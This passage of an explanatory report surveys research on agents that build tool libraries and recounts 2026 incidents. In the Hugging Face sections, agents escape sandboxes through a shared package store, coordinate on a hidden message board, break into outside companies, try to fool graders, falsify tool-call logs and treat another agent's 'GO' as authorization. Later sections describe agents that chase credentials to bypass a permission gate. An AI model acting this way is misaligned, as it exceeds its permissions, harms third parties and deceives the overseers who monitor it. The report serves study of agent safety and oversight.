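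*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes UCT, a system that also removes tools. When the agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, a model writes the code and a test for it in a single step. A sandbox runs the test, another model reviews the code, and the first model revises it until it passes both the test and the review. Since the same model writes the tool and the test, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both. While the agent is idle, UCT merges similar tools and discards those that the agent rarely uses or that often fail.

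The reported gains of 20.86 percent on mathematical questions and 23.04 percent on scientific questions are for UCT as a whole, so they don't measure how much the pruning contributed.

Better evidence that a large collection can do harm comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*. Their method, LOTS, doesn't write or delete any tools. It decides which ones to show the model for each type of task, using a score much like the one that Toolformer used to filter its training examples:

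```text
score of a tool = L(answer, given everything the model saw)
                − L(answer, given the same without the tool's output)

L = average log-probability of the answer's tokens
```

If the answer becomes much less likely without the tool's output, the model was relying on that tool. LOTS averages the scores over many requests of the same type and hides the tools with the lowest averages. The model Qwen3.5-9B got 34.5 percent of the tasks right when it saw all 240 tools. With LOTS, its accuracy stayed at 53.8 percent or higher as the collection grew from 30 tools to 240.

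The score measures only how much the model relied on a tool, so a tool that leads the model to a wrong answer can score as well as one that leads it to the right answer.

### A frozen library and unseen questions

The most direct test of reuse is to build a library of tools, stop changing it, and give the agent new questions. Yang, Liu and colleagues did this in *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (October 2026). A data lake is a large store of tables, documents and raw files that nobody has organised into one database. In one of their examples, the answer is spread over 52 files, one per state, among thousands of others. A coding agent normally finds and cleans such files, answers the question, and then throws the work away.

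In their system, TEAL, an agent called the Worker first answers practice questions. A second agent explores the data lake without seeing the questions and proposes general tools, such as a searchable catalogue of the files. A third reads the records of the Worker's attempts and proposes changes to fix particular problems. Other agents write the code and the instructions for using it.

TEAL never sees the correct answers. To decide whether to keep a change, it has the Worker repeat the questions that prompted the change, and it requires at least one of these reruns to pass three checks:

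1. The Worker used the new or changed tool.
2. It still produced an answer, with at most two extra steps or 20 percent more steps, whichever is greater.
3. If the answer is different, a model that compares the two records doesn't find the old answer better supported.

Otherwise TEAL gets one chance to repair the change before undoing it.

The researchers then froze the library and tested it on 53 new questions from KramaBench, about 1,742 files, and 80 from LakeQA, about 4,180 tables. They limited the number of steps the Worker could take per question. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 as the Worker:

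| Tools available | KramaBench, 15 steps | LakeQA, 15 steps | KramaBench, 30 steps | LakeQA, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and file editor only | 63.2% | 35.8% | 75.7% | 59.6% |
| Library that keeps any tool that runs (ISE) | 66.8% | 25.8% | not tested | not tested |
| TEAL library | 72.5% | 57.5% | 78.5% | 68.3% |

On LakeQA, the rival method ISE did worse than having no library. It had kept a tool that searched the data lake line by line. This tool had worked once on a simple search, but in the test it timed out in 121 of 126 calls and used up the Worker's steps.

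The Worker reused TEAL's tools. With one of the LakeQA libraries, it called the catalogue search on all 80 test questions. On a question about the 2018 violent crime rate in Albany County, the Worker found the right table and answered within four steps. Without the library, it took nine or ten steps and picked the wrong table in two of three attempts.

This is compatible with the earlier critique. The LakeQA questions are all about the same tables, so a good catalogue helps with nearly every one. TEAL might do little for an agent whose tasks have less in common. The gains were also smaller when the Worker was allowed more steps, at 2.8 points on KramaBench with 30 steps. The libraries used in the 30-step tests came from practice under tighter step limits, and some libraries built with 20 to 30 steps led to worse results than having no library.

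The comparison also doesn't fully meet Berlot-Attwell and colleagues' demand for equal computing budgets. Both versions get the same number of steps, but with the library, each prompt is longer and the Worker tends to reason more at each step. Building the library also takes computation, and the researchers used the larger Claude Opus 4.8 to build it.

### Passing a task and failing the contract

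TEAL's checks ask whether a tool helped on the practice questions, which is different from asking whether the tool is correct. A tool's contract is the description of what it should do for every permitted input. Suppose an agent needs to know how long a meeting from 09:30 to 11:00 lasts, and stores this function:

```python
def minutes_between(start, end):
    """Minutes from start to end. If end is earlier
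    than start, it falls on the next day."""
    h1, m1 = map(int, start.split(":"))
    h2, m2 = map(int, end.split(":"))
    return (h2 - h1) * 60 + (m2 - m1)
```

It correctly returns 90, so the task passes. A month later the agent uses the function to add up the hours of someone who worked from 23:30 to 00:15. The contract requires 45 minutes, but the function returns −1,395, which takes more than 23 hours off the total. Nothing crashes, so the agent has no error message to act on.

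EvolveTool-Bench looks for this kind of failure. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe sessions of 11 tasks in a fixed order, during which the agent keeps its library:

| Tasks | Number | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 3 | Use the tools it was given |
| Gap | 2 | Solve a problem that needs a new tool |
| Variant | 2 | Recognise that an earlier tool fits again |
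| Compose | 1 | Combine several tools |
| Regress | 1 | Repeat an earlier kind of task after the library has changed |
| Adversarial | 2 | Handle edge cases or badly formed input |

The full benchmark has nine sessions, but the main experiment used the eight whose tasks a program could grade, with 51 graded tasks in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 went through them with five methods, three times each. Two of the methods are adaptations of published systems that create tools, one of them CREATOR. Afterwards the researchers ran the experiment again, saved every tool, and tested each one on inputs the agent had never seen, typically 11 of them:

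| Method | Tasks completed | Tools tested in the second run | Tools with no correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a tool once, without checking it | 35.8% | 119 | 100% |
| Create no tools | 33.7% | none | – |
| Store written advice instead of tools | 33.2% | none | – |
| Diagnose and rewrite each tool | 29.2% | 19 | 100% |
| Decide whether a tool is needed, then write it | 28.7% | 84 | 91.7% |

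The differences in completed tasks are small enough to be due to chance. Yet 215 of the 222 tools, or 96.8 percent, gave no correct result on any of the new inputs. Most of those 215 didn't crash. Across all the tools, about half the runs on difficult inputs finished without an error.

The researchers' own handwritten tools passed all the tests, so the tests were possible to pass. Haiku also wrote one tool, a checker for data records, that passed every test in each of the three runs. Many of the 215 tools that failed may have been useless from the start, since only about a third of the tasks succeeded and agents that created no tools did about as well.

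It is also odd that so many tools failed every test, since even a faulty tool like `minutes_between` would pass any test that doesn't cross midnight. Some of the zeros may come from a mismatch between what the tool does and what the test checks. In a smaller experiment with a Claude Sonnet model, one of the tools that scored zero was `hmac_sha256`, which computes a standard security code with Python's own packages. It is hard to see how such a tool could be wrong every time unless the test required another format or a different task. The exact figure of 96.8 percent therefore needs confirmation, ideally with other models.

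In one session of the Sonnet experiment, the agent wrote a tool for decoding a binary file format and completed 95 percent of the session, but the tool then got every unseen input wrong.

### Tools that work but are unsafe

A tool can also meet its contract and still be dangerous. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent picks up while improving itself. In one experiment, they gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. In one pair, the first task was to unpack an archive into a folder, and the agent might write and store a tool to do it. The second was to unpack another archive, which might contain a file with a path such as `../etc/passwd`. A tool that doesn't check file paths can write that file outside the folder and overwrite a system file.

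On average, the eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of the second tasks. The rates ranged from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of "over 76%", which is higher than any of its detailed results.) Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about its low rate.

The stored tool itself was insecure in 34.5 percent of cases. In another 31 percent, the agent used a secure tool unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. One agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The tool could have passed a review at that point, but the agent later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

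The main results don't include agents that write new code for the second task, and such agents might have made the same mistakes. So the experiment shows that agents store and reuse unsafe tools, but not that reusing tools makes agents less safe.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested agents that adopted tools from outside. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28 percent of the time, and the worst two refused 0.27 percent. Adding an instruction to assess the project's safety first raised the best model's refusal rate to 69 percent, but the model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmless projects a warned agent would turn down.

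### Whether tool growth is irreversible

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, make a stronger claim. Their paper, from June 2026, is about agents that keep changes from one session to the next and make them without asking a person each time. According to the paper, once a dangerous tool enters such an agent's library and proves useful, it stays there for good, "creating an irreversible capability ratchet". (A ratchet is a mechanism that turns in only one direction.)

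Part of the argument is convincing. A prompt injection normally loses its effect when the session ends, but an agent that writes the attacker's instructions into a tool will load them again later. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to modify itself, and report that all 40 persisted and that the agent's security scanner blocked only one. It is unclear how a blocked attack could persist, unless they tested the scanner separately.

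Persistent changes can still be reversed, though. UCT discards tools, and TEAL undoes changes that fail its checks. People can also reverse changes, as Ronacher does when he throws away skills he no longer needs. The paper itself says that changes to a model's weights can't be precisely rolled back, "unlike text-space modifications", which would include changes to a tool's source code. It also lists CREATOR among the agents that keep their changes, although CREATOR wrote a new tool for every question in its main experiments.

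The rest of the claim depends on why a system deletes tools. UCT discards tools that are rarely used or often fail, so it would keep a dangerous tool that is popular and works well. LOTS would also keep showing the model any tool whose output the model relied on. The postmark-mcp package would have done well by these standards, because it sent every email correctly while copying them to a stranger. Pruning by usefulness can therefore produce the ratchet that Lin and colleagues describe, even though nothing prevents an operator from deleting the tool.

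### What review, versioning and removal would have to achieve

Shao and colleagues suggest two safety checks but haven't tested them. A program would scan each new tool for known weaknesses before the agent stores it, and a model would judge the tool again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check matters because nearly half of the unsafe cases in their experiment involved a secure tool. Neither check would find the midnight error, which isn't a security flaw. Finding that error requires tests based on the contract, preferably written by somebody other than the model that wrote the function.

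Tools also change after review. TEAL revised its catalogue search 14 times, and UCT can merge two tools that used to behave differently. Each version therefore needs its own saved code and test results, and a new version should have to pass the tests of the old one. If it fails, the operator needs to be able to restore the old version and find out which tasks used the new one. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose watching for three warning signs before each release:

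- Tasks still succeed, but a reused tool does worse on unseen inputs.
- The agent reuses tools more often, but a smaller share of those uses end in success.
- A task fails that needs the same ability as an earlier task that passed.

The researchers expect these checks to add little overhead, since saving the records takes milliseconds. But someone still has to write the unseen tests, and the researchers had not finished the grading for one of their three subject areas.

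Operators have to remove dangerous tools as well as unused ones, and deleting one file may not be enough. Voyager's skills call each other, so removing one can break others, and any skill that contains a copy of the bad code will still run it. Some of TEAL's tools come with data prepared in advance, including a 6-gigabyte index of the values in the tables. If a company deletes a customer's records from the data lake, that index may still contain them. The operator also has to revoke any password the tool could have leaked and correct the instructions that led the agent to write the tool, or the agent may write it again.

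## Agents that acted without authorization in 2026

A model that writes its own tools still needs someone to give it access to a system, unless its code finds an exposed password or a security flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found both and used them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. On 16 July it disclosed that it had been attacked "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried out the attack, and it disclosed this publicly a day later.

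### What the agents were supposed to be able to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular flaw, which it must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the safeguards that normally block hacking. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market in a version with safeguards.

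Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct connection to the internet. It could install software from a store of packages inside OpenAI's network, but the store itself could reach the internet, and the agents all shared it. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how much further they got:

| | Access OpenAI intended | Access the agents obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Software packages from the internal store | The public internet |
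| Other agents | None | A shared message board |
| OpenAI's systems | A sandbox and a practice target | Administrator control of the package store and, by 19 July, of a research cluster |
| Hugging Face | None | Commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, full control of at least one machine, and four private code repositories |

Nobody had granted the access listed in the right-hand column. The agents got into Hugging Face with its users' passwords and tokens, which somebody had left in a public dataset, and then used flaws in Hugging Face's software to gain more access.

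### Warning signs from May onwards

On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the package store and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. More notes followed, and by 26 May agents had found a way onto the internet.

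An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

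OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. The company's responders had identified it eight days before the investigation began, but this information apparently didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests.

### The break-in

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company examining what happened next. Two came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and, late on 8 July, started a new message board to ask for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using it.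 By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents divided the work. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents with little remaining budget, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group information.

On 10 July an agent found the Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. (OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.) Early the next morning the same agent made Hugging Face's servers return files that should have been private. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. OpenAI says they went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

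Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they think an outside process probably killed the agents. The attack had therefore mostly died down by 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

OpenAI still hadn't noticed by 19 July, when it got an alert about agents that were now attacking its own research systems. While investigating, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same incident.

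### The harm

The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. They copied some private data into public datasets, where anyone could have downloaded it, and took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They also changed a private code repository, though the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

The agents worked through other people's accounts, running commands in a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and storing files in someone's account at a service that OpenAI doesn't name. Fortune (2026) reports that four services besides Hugging Face were affected. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

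The attack did little damage compared with what was possible, since 700 agents with the same access and a different aim could have deleted the data. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. An engineer who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

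### Isolation failed in an ordinary way

Part of the explanation is technical. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections but left a shared service that could make them on an agent's behalf. The agents found previously unknown security flaws in several of the later steps, as OpenAI stresses, but they didn't need one to create the first message board. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the package store, and they used it to leave notes.

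OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but these didn't run on the hacking tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved the monitors after it knew about this kind of behavior, so this is weak evidence about how they would handle a different incident.

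Better isolation would probably have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. It doesn't explain why they were trying to get out.

### A check that didn't exist

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, because the flaw doesn't let anyone reach the flag. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

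Within hours of starting the new board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, but the agents spent the following days looking for ways to fool one.

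Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped it held records of other ExploitGym runs, from which they could learn how the scoring worked. The evidence for this is fairly good. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they would have had little reason to search for one. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title, adds that the investigators found the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. The agent that had handed out so many assignments also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the search turned up nothing useful for its plan to replace the practice targets with easier ones.

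OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. Some did look for them. But according to OpenAI's other account of the incident, in many cases agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. That behavior fits the investigators' reading better.

Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that, in one training run behind the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways around a problem. Sometimes this worked and earned a reward. One agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time there, and the grader counted the task as a success.

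### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators could study only 7 to 13 July in detail, and they were limited to seven agreed questions. They couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted there.

The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much for them to read. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't say explicitly that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

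The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either, because some agents had learned to falsify the record of their tool calls, which is normally the best evidence of what an agent did. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent made a tool call that was recorded as one command while a different one ran. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but they are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

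### Whether the agents misunderstood their task

A mistake about scope doesn't explain most of what happened. Each agent had instructions to use one particular flaw in one program, and many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" but continued because it might help reach the goal. Others refused, including one that wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part.

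In a related mistake, one agent accepted permission from another that had no right to give it. The first agent had stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to harm a real company. The second then posted "GO" on the message board with a deadline of six minutes, and the first treated this as authorization. Prompt injections also come from sources with no right to give orders, but this message came from another of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had trained its models to work with one another when they had a tool for it.

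Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, although some may have done so only briefly.

### Tests at Anthropic and at the UK AI Security Institute

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code, and it ran on 15 systems. In the earlier postmark-mcp case, a person had published the package.

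A mistake about scope is more plausible when a test is set up wrongly. If an agent is told that everything on the network is a practice target, but somebody has accidentally connected that network to the internet, the agent may attack a real company while following its instructions. But this can't explain every case at Anthropic. Shortly before the disclosure, The Decoder reported that, according to METR, Anthropic had described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, which is much closer to what happened at OpenAI.

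The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reviewed 122 of its own runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 10 of them. Wijk and colleagues link to the institute's incident report when they mention that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

| Tests | Size | What agents did without authorization | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
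| OpenAI, July | Tens of thousands of agents | About 1,200 used the board, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face | Pursuit of a score, after isolation failed |
| Anthropic, from April | Not given | Broke into three organisations | Failed isolation, possibly with a mistake about scope |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 runs | 19 internet actions in 10 runs | Unclear from the counts alone |

### What the rates can and can't show

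Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could easily be from about 4 to 14 percent, even if every run was independent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 gives 16 percent, which overstates the share of runs because an agent that has gone online once can easily do it again in the same run.

Lack of independence is a bigger problem for the Hugging Face figures, because the 700 agents read the same messages and copied each other. Their actions are closer to one event than to 700. The share that took part also depends on which agents one counts. Over 90 percent of the agents already on the board took part, but the 1,200 that found the board were at most about 6 percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched.

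The conditions also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI's agents were told to hack something, had no safeguards against hacking, and in many cases had days to work on an impossible task. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that the setting strongly affects how often models attack such systems, though OpenAI designed the test itself and calls some of the related results preliminary.

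A low rate can still produce many incidents. If a behavior occurs in 8.2 percent of test runs and is a hundred times rarer in a product, it will happen about 820 times in a million runs. This example is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's reduction applies to the institute's tests. The institute's number shows that unsanctioned actions happen often enough to find in a small sample, but it is not much use for predicting what a customer's agent will do.

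### The first pause

On 20 July OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests and cut most connections between its research sandboxes and the internet. It then shut down the research model and others derived from it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet.

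In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Several of OpenAI's changes address the causes directly. Monitors must now read the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which might have helped on 27 June. In training, graders now reward a model for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely, whereas before it might have been rewarded only for finishing the task.

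### The pause on tool use

These measures didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the decision to other incidents in which agents had probed government websites, and reports that it was the second pause in three months.

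The wording was broader than the headlines about a training pause suggested, because it covered models that were already trained if they had tools. It was also narrower, since it didn't cover models that only produce text.

The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, and announced this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The company said in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* that the agents had escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws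 the agents had used and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

OpenAI also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that would take more effort to exploit, and the agents in July had made a great deal of effort. OpenAI seems to have decided on its own when it was safe to restart.

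On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of some of OpenAI's defences. The review, carried out earlier in the year, had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. By 22 October OpenAI's own review of past agent activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

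## Permissions, human approval and official rules

In Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Tool Use* (2023), Bruce Schneier, an expert on computer security, and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed limits on models that use tools. OpenAI had announced ChatGPT plugins six months earlier, and researchers at Microsoft were planning to connect models to millions of APIs. Schneier and Sanders made three main proposals:

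1. Grade tools by what they can do. Looking up information, calculating and reading sensors carry a small risk. Sending messages to other people, or operating physical objects such as locks, carries a much larger one.
2. Take special care with combinations, because each kind of tool makes the others more dangerous.
3. Consider requiring a verified human for sensitive transactions, even if this slows them down.

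AI products now commonly check some actions more strictly than others. Claude Code lets the model read files freely and edit those in the project folder, and checks most other actions before they run. In company workspaces, ChatGPT by default asks only before important changes.

Products still mostly check one action at a time, and users choose which tools to connect, so dangerous combinations of tools get less attention. Willison's "lethal trifecta" describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Many products ask for human approval, but few verify that a human gave it.

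### Where to set a limit

Approval is only one of several places to limit an agent. They differ in how well they work when the model can write and run its own code:

| Place | Example | Does it hold if the model writes code? |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | The assistant has no tool for deleting mail | Only if its code can't reach the mail service |
| Credential | The mail service gives it a token that can only read | Yes, unless it finds a stronger credential |
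| Sandbox | Its code can connect only to the calendar | Yes, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
| Approval prompt | The user confirms each payment | Only if the code can't pay without going through the prompt |
| Law | Somebody has to compensate the victim | Yes, but only after the harm |

Limiting the credential is the most direct way to apply least privilege, which means granting only the access a task requires. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft issues short-lived tokens with minimal permissions even for traffic inside the company, and warns against "full mailbox access where read-only would do". He also advises developers to fetch a credential when the agent makes a call instead of loading it when the server starts, because an administrator can't effectively withdraw a token already in a running program's memory.

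Models can also request more access than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check stopped it.

### An assistant with a mailbox, a calendar and a payment account

Suppose the assistant that invited Anya to coffee can also manage the user's calendar and pay bills. A reasonable set of controls might look like this:

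| Action | Can the user undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail or the calendar | Nothing changes, but a leak is permanent | Read-only token, and no way to send what it reads to strangers |
| Draft a reply | Yes | None |
| Add a private calendar entry | Yes | A log, so the user can find it and remove it |
| Send an email or invitation | No | The user approves the text and the recipient |
| Move mail to the bin | Yes, until the service empties it | A log and a limit on the number of messages |
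| Delete mail permanently | No | No permission |
| Forward all mail to another address | Only for future mail | No permission |
| Pay a regular bill | Not reliably | A fixed payee, with limits on each payment and on the total |
| Pay somebody new | Not reliably | The bank asks the user to confirm the payee and amount |

A limit on total spending is easy to forget. If the assistant may pay up to $50 at a time without asking, an attacker can have it make 20 payments of $49 and collect $980. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested an attack that splits a payment this way. The attack succeeded every time unless there was a limit on the total, which always stopped it.

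The paper mainly proposes tying each approval to the action's real effect, such as a particular payment to a particular account. On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, this method produced an average of 0.75 approval prompts per task and blocked none of the tasks. But simulated users answered the prompts, so the result is little evidence of how carefully people would read them.

Rules that ban a type of action also depend on each tool being classified correctly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model classify MCP tools from their names, descriptions and schemas. When Yan simulated such rules, the system missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, even though none of the descriptions was deliberately misleading.

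### When the assistant has a shell

With a shell, the assistant could use one kind of command to do anything in the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for the user to approve `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the computer run whatever the file contains.

Many users no longer see approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5 percent of users of the command-line version have allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent have allowed every command for a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

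Auto mode ignores those broad permissions and replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls. This keeps out instructions injected into those results, but the classifier may have to judge code that the agent downloaded without having its contents.

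Written rules are weaker because they work only if the model follows them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares rules files with a gate outside the agent that refuses destructive requests. In one run, an agent using a DeepSeek model tried to purge a calendar, and the gate refused seven times. The agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Giving the agent a read-only token would not have been enough, because it had access to a stronger one.

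The experiment was too small to show how much the gate helps in general. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the result was inconclusive by its creator's criteria. The calendar case still shows why the limit should be somewhere the agent can't change it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around both a sandbox and a lack of permissions, so relying on more than one limit is safer.

### How carefully people approve

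Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, whose earlier post put the figure at 93 percent. The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of the requests were bad. But users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude shows them, so they seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts.

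Anthropic tested this by having a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in one of the prompts. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer normally does. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was making auto mode the default. But low stakes don't easily explain the drop from 17 to 5 percent, because the stakes were the same throughout. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many.

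Yan's independent study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions involving email, travel, payments and private data, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for:

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks the user about the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
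| The user sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model in the second row referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so somebody approved every one that went ahead. In the third row, people could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules and approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups. Yan recruited some of them later, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Nobody's real money or mail was at risk.

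These people didn't always agree with the researcher about what counted as a bad action. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but was mostly harmless. But 17 of the 29 people whose rules made the assistant ask before permanently deleting an old timesheet approved the deletion.

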